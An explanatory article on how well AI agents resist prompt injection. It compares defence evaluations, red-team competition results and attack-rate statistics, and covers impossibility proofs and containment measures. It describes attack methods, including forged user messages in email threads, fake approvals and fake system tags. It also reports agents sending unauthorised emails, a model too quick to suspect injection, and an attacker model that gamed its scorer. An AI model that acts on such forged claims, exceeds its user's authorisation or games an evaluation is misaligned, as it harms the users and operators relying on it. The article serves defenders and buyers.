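| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to resist jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
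| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the safe response | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify incoming text | Search | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifies incoming text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | Search | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

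AgentDojo's own attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers didn't test them all with the same benchmarks and attackers.

People did even better than the software. On a selection of scenarios that both attacked, the search method succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence can therefore survive an automated attack and still have weaknesses that people will find. The comparison doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker, because it sets hundreds of people against one program.

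These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. In attacks on the classifiers, the search program received the confidence score after each attempt, and the researchers didn't try to limit how much computing power they used. But 76% of attacks succeeded against MELON even when the attacker knew nothing about it. Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should assume a well-informed attacker with ample resources, as specialists in other areas of computer security do.

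Despite these results, Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of the injections that companies have found on public web pages. The results also don't cover every kind of defence. None of the twelve defences tested was an isolation design such as CaMeL, and none used a model trained against an attacker as strong as GPT-Red.

Automated tests can also count failed attacks as successes. While attacking StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited a quirk of the scoring without defeating the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the attacks scored as successful by hand.

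### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan runs public competitions to collect attacks from people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan organised with several model developers, AISI and its US counterpart. In three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

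The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as email or a shopping service, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Participants saw the conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, but they can sometimes follow up after the agent responds, whereas participants could plant only one message.

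In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if software confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply to the user had concealed it. An attack that did the damage but left a clue in the reply counted as a failure, even though a user whose agent has just wired money to a stranger is not much better off for learning about it from the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but its official rate was 8.5% because it hid what it had done in only about half of those cases.

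Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts. Participants still attacked it successfully at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results, and they did so against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Both models are now old, but the gap between 0.5% of attempts and 35% of scenarios shows why a report should give both figures.

Gray Swan reuses successful attacks as a benchmark by replaying them against other models. This takes little effort and tests every model on the same text. But the benchmark's difficulty depends heavily on which models the attacks originally beat. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made mostly of attacks on weak models would make a strong model look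 almost invulnerable.

Replayed attacks are also no longer adaptive. People wrote them while watching another model respond, and nobody has revised them for the model being tested. A new model's score therefore partly measures how well old attacks carry over to it.

### Comparing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic and OpenAI both published results from newer versions of this benchmark in 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds, averaged across the scenarios, was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's report and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's. The two tests differ, so these figures don't establish that Astra is four times as vulnerable.

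| | Anthropic's test of Opus 5 | OpenAI's test of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the set | 1,130 | 1,810 |
| When people wrote them | First quarter of 2026 | First quarter and April 2026 |
| Extra safeguards on the developer's own model | Off | On |
| Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test | 20.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on OpenAI's test than on Anthropic's, so OpenAI's may have been harder, possibly because of the April attacks. The gap could also come from differences in how the two companies ran Sol, since Anthropic used the public version, which may have had safeguards around it.

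Sol can serve as a rough common measure. Attackers succeeded a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against Sol in one test, and about a third as often against Astra as against Sol in the other. This favours Opus 5, whose result is more impressive because it had no extra safeguards. But the comparison assumes that the added attacks would have been equally effective against all three models, and the competition's transfer results suggest otherwise. Opus 5 probably resists this family of attacks better than Astra does, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. To settle the comparison, one tester would have to run the same attacks against both models with the same safeguards.

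Attack rates may not be comparable even when models are tested with the same attacker. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, learned its methods partly by attacking Claude models, so it may be less effective against models with different weaknesses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* advises caution for this reason when comparing different companies' models.

Both companies have since released newer models, so a buyer needs results for the exact model on offer. Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the Gray Swan benchmark. Opus 5.5 has succeeded Opus 5, and Anthropic sells its latest model as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that the two are the same underlying model but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. An attack rate measured without safeguards would apply to both, but a rate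 measured with one version's safeguards might not apply to the other.

### One model, several attack rates

A model can resist injections well in one kind of work and badly in another. Anthropic tested its models in three settings, with extended reasoning on and extra safeguards off. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

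| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 |

Mythos 5 was among the safest models in the coding tests, but attackers beat it in more than half of the browsing scenarios. Sonnet 5 came out before Opus 5 but resisted attacks better in coding and browsing, so replacing it with Opus 5 would reduce protection in those two areas. Opus 5 resisted attacks better in computer use and on the Gray Swan benchmark.

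The columns aren't comparable with one another. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use but ten in browsing. The coding attacker practised on earlier models, while the computer use attacker practised on the test scenarios. A tester who gave browser attackers 200 attempts would probably report more broken scenarios.

Turning off reasoning can also raise or lower the attack rate. For Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in browsing. A company that turns reasoning off to save money can't assume that a published rate measured with reasoning on will apply.

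In the browsing test, auto mode, which checks both incoming text and outgoing actions, stopped every attack on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. It let attacks through in one scenario with Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore made far more difference to Mythos 5 than to Sonnet 5. A buyer who runs the model through Anthropic's API wouldn't get that protection automatically.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, but a small true rate would often produce it too. If attackers could beat a share q of scenarios like these, the chance of seeing no success in 129 would be (1 − q)¹²⁹, which is still 5% when q is 2.3%. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of around 2%, or a higher rate for kinds of attack it didn't include. PromptArmor, a security company, says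 that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such a result, but a perfect score on a benchmark may mean only that nobody has tried the right test yet.

### From one attempt to many

If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

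P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Here, (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k attempts fail. For Astra's 0.21% failure rate in OpenAI's internal test, the formula gives a 3.1% chance of at least one breach in 15 attempts, 50% in about 330, and about 88% in 1,000.

These figures are useful as a warning, but measured results don't follow the formula. The next table compares its predictions with testers' results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from SuperAlign, a site that took them from Anthropic's system card.

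| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Testers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, an older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test in Anthropic's report | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The formula overestimates because attack success rates differ between scenarios. If a test has two scenarios, one where attacks succeed 40% of the time and one where they never do, the average success rate is 20% per attempt, and the formula predicts an 89% chance of a breach within ten attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly succeed in the first scenario and never in the second, so the average chance of a breach is about 50%. The formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, rises more slowly as p grows, so applying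 it to the average p always gives at least as large an answer as applying it to each scenario and averaging the results.

Opus 5 is an extreme case. In the computer use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against it succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. More attempts in the other 13 might also have failed. The important question for a buyer is whether the agent's work resembles that one scenario or the other 13.

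A formula based on the first attempt may instead underestimate the danger if the attacker learns from each failure. In Gray Swan's competition, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. It rose more sharply for some models, probably when participants found an attack they could reuse.

If anyone can buy an agent, an attacker can rehearse on a private copy and send the target only the version of the attack that works. Radware's researchers did much the same when they refined their email attack on Deep Research until it succeeded every time. Anthropic notes about its own tests that a real attacker couldn't send the same person 1,000 malicious emails without being noticed, and usually doesn't know the details of the agent. But a limit on incoming messages doesn't prevent rehearsals, because those emails never go to the target.

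At a success rate of 0.21%, 2.1 of every 1,000 injections succeed on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Independence affects only how the successes cluster. With 1,000 unrelated attacks, there would usually be a few successes. With one attack copied 1,000 times, there might be none or a great many, depending on whether the model is vulnerable to that particular text.

### Gaps in what developers publish

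Developers choose which tests to report, and until recently some reported very little. A VentureBeat comparison of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 models found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of work and shown how some changed with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published one score for known attacks through connected services, and Google had published no injection results for its models. OpenAI has since added the Gray Swan results for up to 15 attempts.

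Companies have a reason not to publish attack rates, because journalists can quote the bad ones. VentureBeat could highlight the 31% attack rate for Opus 4.8 in a browser only because Anthropic had disclosed it. A buyer should treat a missing rate as unknown, which is worse than a moderate rate with a clear account of the test.

Relying on an in-house attacker such as GPT-Red is another weakness, because an outside test can rank the models differently. The cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's internal test. But on the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's report, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Anthropic has a commercial interest in publishing poor results for a rival, but the attacks came from a competition run by an outside company.

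Outside tests can overstate how much a model has improved. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that succeeded against their models so that they can fix the weaknesses. If a developer trains on these attacks, its next model may improve more on Gray Swan's tests than against attackers in general. New scenarios in each competition reduce this risk but don't remove it, because participants reuse methods that have worked before.

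Both companies have also retired tests on which their models scored almost perfectly, so trends are hard to follow over several releases. Anthropic used to offer outsiders rewards for attacking each new model and report the results, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the system card.

The most serious omission from both companies' injection results is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with the same safeguards on. A reader can learn that auto mode stopped every browser attack on Opus 5, but not how many harmless tasks it interrupted in the same test.

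### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer comparing agents should ask each seller five questions:

- Which surface did you test? A coding result says little about an agent that browses the web or reads email, as the figures for Mythos 5 show.
- How many attempts did attackers have, and does the rate count attempts or scenarios? The most useful reports give both, at several numbers of attempts.
- Which safeguards were on? The answer should match the configuration the buyer will get, including the reasoning setting.
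- Did the attackers adapt to this model and its defences? The seller should be able to explain who they were, what they knew, and whether the developer had already trained the model against them.
- How many ordinary tasks did the agent complete in the same configuration? If approvals count as part of the defence, the buyer should also ask how many the user had to give.

If an answer is missing, the buyer can run a small test with the agent's real tools and permissions but dummy data. The test is worthwhile even when the answers are good, because no published benchmark includes the buyer's own mix of documents, accounts and rules. The result needs the same caution as a published one, since even if attackers fail in all 30 scenarios, the true attack success rate for similar scenarios could still be nearly 10%. A test of that size can expose a bad defence, but it isn't enough evidence to let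 an agent make payments or publish software without further limits.

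## Whether prompt injection can be eliminated or only contained

Suppose the example developer wants to stop approving every release and let the assistant publish software by itself. The developer could wait for a better model and then drop the approval step, but only if that model will ignore every planted instruction. If some injections will always work, an approval or some other limit has to stay, however good the model becomes. Anyone about to give an agent more power faces the same choice. Published attack rates can't show whether some injections will always work, because a test includes only the attacks that somebody tried.

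Researchers disagree about whether prompt injection can be eliminated or only contained, partly because the term covers two failures. An agent may treat a stranger's text as an order from its user, or it may attribute the text correctly but rely on a lie in it. Preventing the first failure would not necessarily prevent the second.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a database attack that is nearly 30 years old. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few were protected against it. A decade of break-ins led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites.

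The fix for SQL injection was the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. If a visitor types a command to delete a table into a username field, the database doesn't run it and only searches for a user with that text as their name.

In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar cure. Engineers can keep commands and data apart in a database because it processes them differently, but a language model doesn't separate them this way. Developers try to add this separation by detecting injections, training the model to favour real instructions and marking outside text. David C concludes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

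The post describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only reduce how often a model gets confused and how much harm that causes. The post therefore recommends fixed limits on what the system can do and warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

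David C also likes a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's issue, the example assistant could do only what the stranger could do, such as comment or propose a change. This would make the assistant less useful, because it could no longer fix the reported bug unless the developer accepted the change.

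### What the impossibility proofs cover

David C's argument is about how current models work and stops short of a proof. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers one for models that represent instructions and data in the same way internally and don't enforce any separation between them. It combines three results:

- The model can't reliably work out from its internal representation where a piece of text came from.
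- Untrusted text takes part in the computation that determines what the model does.
- Training uses a finite number of examples, but there are infinitely many ways to word the same request.

The paper compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which data spills out of its allotted memory and can run as a program. Engineers spent decades adding partial defences before languages that manage memory safely largely contained the problem. The paper raises the hope of a similar change in AI, with separate channels for instructions and data built into the model, and its proof doesn't apply to a model built that way.

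*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a wrapper, software that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. Let f(x) measure how far the model's response to a prompt x departs from acceptable behaviour, and let τ be the most the operator will accept. The wrapper turns x into D(x). Suppose it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so that D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ. Suppose also that D is continuous, so that a tiny change in x causes only a tiny change in D(x).

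If a prompt z lies exactly on the boundary, where f(z) = τ, there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The wrapper leaves all safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must leave z unchanged too. It can therefore change the dangerous prompts just beyond z only slightly, and where f rises steeply enough, some of them stay dangerous.

This result also has a narrow scope. A filter that discards a whole email when its suspicion score passes a threshold isn't continuous, and the paper exempts systems that may reject a prompt, though such systems also reject some harmless ones. Neither proof covers a harness that refuses a forbidden tool call, as CaMeL's does, because the proofs concern what a model can be tricked into attempting. An agent with no payment tool, for example, can't send money even if its model is tricked into trying.

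In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that prevention is known to be "impossible in the general case". He is therefore right only with some qualification. A commenter on the post objected that a different architecture might escape the problem, and this possibility is consistent with the proof about shared representations.

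### Injection as a false claim about the situation

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data wouldn't be enough. In their example, an agent receives an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that "this request has been approved by the department head". The email contains no hidden command, but the agent needs to know whether the department head approved the refund. If it ignores every such statement, it will refuse genuine refunds along with fraudulent ones.

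They analyse the problem with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum. According to this theory, whether it is acceptable to pass on information depends on the norms of the setting. A patient's test results may properly go to the patient's doctor, for example, but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from passing on information to taking actions. Each norm has five parameters, and an attacker can lie about any of them. For the refund, the lies might look like this:

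| Parameter | Question for the agent | Possible lie |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The attacker writes in an employee's name. |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The attacker gives their own bank account as the employee's. |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The email says the money comes from the sender's budget, but it comes from another team's. |
| Information type | What kind of action is this? | The email describes a new payment as a refund. |
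| Transmission principle | On what authority? | The attacker invents the department head's approval. |

Familiar injections fit the same scheme. An attacker who adds a fake system tag to text is lying about who sent it. An attacker who writes an instruction to ignore earlier prompts is claiming authority they don't have.

An agent that gets all five parameters right still has to judge whether the action is legitimate. Suppose an email asks it to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming the meeting serves the user if this is true, but an attacker could make the same claim falsely to get the agent to confirm.

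### The trade-off between two mistakes

From these examples, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that any fixed rule will either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests. An appendix turns this into a theorem. Let w⁺ be a situation in which an action is appropriate, and w⁻ an attack in which it isn't. Suppose the agent receives exactly the same information in both, including the results of any checks. It must then act with the same probability p in both, so

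P(carries out the attack) + P(blocks the genuine request) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of these probabilities is therefore ½ or more. An agent that pays 20% of such refunds falls for 20% of the matching attacks and refuses 80% of the matching genuine requests. A more intelligent model can't improve on this, because it would still lack the fact it needs.

The proof is short and correct, but its conclusion depends on the assumption that the two situations look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show such a pair exists in every deployment. They add that a trusted check of whether the action is appropriate would remove the ambiguity.

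### How agents handled false claims

To find out how often this matters, they generated 4,200 pairs of work emails, identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had permission to reply. In the other, it said only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contained a phrase such as "ignore all instructions".

Two of Meta's injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 AUROC at distinguishing the versions. AUROC is the ranking score that Dong and colleagues used for their probes, and guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers look for the typical wording of injections, so they may still catch ordinary attacks, but these scores show that they are no use against a plausible lie.

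The next test compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained with SecAlign to resist prompt injection. Each model could send email, and its system prompt told it to do so when appropriate. The table shows how often the model sent a reply even though the user had asked only for something like a summary.

| Model | Email without the false claim | Email with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% |
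| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% |

SecAlign made the model worse at respecting the user's request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have suited a simpler setting, in which the model only had to ignore obvious injections. But the false claim raised the rate of unauthorised replies by only three or four percentage points for either model. Most of these replies happened without the claim, so they are better evidence of rogue actions than of successful deception.

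SecAlign also made the model worse at flagging injections. On a separate set of 4,300 human-written injections, neither model sent any email. But when the user asked for a warning about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

Adaptive attacks succeeded in 145 of 150 scenarios, or 96.7%, compared with 0.67% for the original fixed emails. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to deceive an assistant running on the same model, in scenarios where the user hadn't authorised a reply. The attacker had three runs per scenario, with up to 15 emails per run. After each failure, it received another model's assessment of whether the assistant had mistaken the claimed permission for the user's own words.

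Most often, the attacker forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the email thread. In one scenario, the assistant correctly identified the original email as an injection. After the attacker added a fake reply from the user, Michelle, the assistant reasoned that Michelle had "explicitly stated" that it should answer such messages. The best emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, succeeding 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

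The 96.7% figure comes from conditions that favored the attacker. The system prompt told the assistant to act without asking the user, and its only tool sent email, so it couldn't look in Michelle's sent mail for the quoted message. The attacker could read the system prompt, and the harm was only an unwanted reply. The models are also several releases old. The result is good evidence that an agent judges authority badly from the text alone, but it is a poor estimate of how often an email product would fail.

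Better models did resist attackers who had to rely on persuasion instead of forged permission, for example by saying that every other department had already confirmed. These attacks rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, although some of those emails broke the rules by claiming that the user had agreed.

Some failures occurred without an attacker and became much rarer when the user added an instruction. In 100 email threads, a colleague asked for one thing the user had authorised and one the user hadn't, such as confirming a deal with an outside supplier. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, zero and zero.

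Experience with the job also helped. In another 300 scenarios, a user gave the agent a loosely worded responsibility, and someone then made a request that went beyond it. Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time with no history, but 7.0% after it had handled some legitimate requests. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. An attacker can also shape this history by sending harmless requests until a harmful one seems normal.

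### Checking the claim instead of judging the text

The theorem no longer applies once the agent can learn something that the attacker can't fake. Before allowing the refund, the harness could look up the request in the company's approval system, where only a genuine request would have a record. In Michelle's case, a search of her sent mail would have exposed the forged message.

A signed approval does the same job without a lookup. When the department head approves a refund, a program combines the employee's name, the amount, the bank account and an expiry date with a secret key to produce a digital signature. The harness checks the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker changes the account number, the check fails. Ordinary software has to do the checking, and the agent must not be able to use the secret key, or an injection could make it sign its own approvals.

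ROPE, the defence that accepted a link only from Dana's verified address, already works somewhat like this. CaMeL's policy blocked the same link even when it was genuine. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict this kind of lost work when a defence cuts an agent off from outside content. Verification can recover some of that work without requiring the agent to trust the text.

The agent can't recover all of this information. No system records whether a client is really about to leave. An attacker may also trick the department head into approving the refund, or break into Dana's mailbox and write from her real address. The agent can ask its user, who may know the answer, but people who get too many questions stop reading them.

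The theorem also gives both mistakes equal weight, while an operator usually doesn't. An employee whose genuine refund is held back waits a day for a person to deal with it, but the company may never recover the money from a false one. The operator can therefore have the agent refuse every unverified claim where a mistake would be expensive and accept most of them where it would be trivial. This works well as long as unverifiable claims with expensive mistakes are rare. If they make up most of the job, the agent will hand nearly everything back to a person.

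### Managing an agent like a member of staff

OpenAI thinks agents need to be managed much like employees whom strangers try to deceive. In its view, recognising social engineering with a filter is the same problem as detecting lies, often without the necessary context. The Prompt Guard results support this. OpenAI advises developers to place the same controls on an agent that a human in its position would have.

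OpenAI predicts that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist social engineering better than a person, but says using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. The comparison with staff gives no reason to expect perfect resistance even from such a model, since companies train employees to recognise fraud and still limit how much each of them can pay out.

The comparison has weaknesses. A clerk who doubts an email can telephone the department head, but an agent can check only if somebody has given it a way to. A story that fools one clerk may also fail with the next, while every copy of a model may fall for the same email. The company therefore needs a daily limit on what all its agents together can pay, in addition to a refund limit for each agent.

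Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor, warns that some controls designed for people fail with agents (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In some attacks Fogel describes, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because the agent already had permission to run everything the attack needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox. Fogel wants monitoring and automatic containment that work as fast as the agent does.

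### Whether better models will end the problem

The best evidence for optimism is that Claude Opus 5, with auto mode on, withstood every attack in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling it "our least prompt injectable model yet". Seven months earlier, OpenAI had admitted that a full solution might never come, according to The Decoder.

The progress is real, but the perfect score covers only browsing. In Anthropic's other tests, even with incoming text filtered, attackers beat Opus 5 in four of 40 coding scenarios and one of 14 computer use scenarios. These tests don't show how the model would respond to a forged approval that looks like ordinary business, since Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used older models.

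A good result on one test can wrongly suggest that prompt injection is nearly solved. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, tied with Sonnet 5 for the best result in a week-long prize contest covering tool use, coding and computer use. Only 0.19% of human experts' attacks on it succeeded. In the browser test without safeguards, however, 31.5% of attacks on it succeeded.

More training doesn't always help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. A model can also become too suspicious and block genuine requests. According to Anthropic's report on Sonnet 5, some of the company's staff who tried the model before its release complained of "oversensitivity to suspected prompt injection".

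Attackers may also find methods that don't require the model to follow their instructions. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in Claude Code that he said got past auto mode 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, recounts that in a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison later corrected his description of the attack as prompt injection, because the model had never followed an attacker's instructions. The surrounding files had made an ordinary step dangerous, so even a model immune to prompt injection could have run the same program.

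Better models will probably make it rare for an agent to obey a stranger's command, and a new architecture might prevent it entirely. Neither change would enable an agent to determine whether an approval in an email is genuine. The example developer can reasonably let a more resistant model do more work that is easy to undo. But before the agent can publish software on its own, the build server should require something that no email or issue can supply, such as the developer's signature on the exact files in the release.
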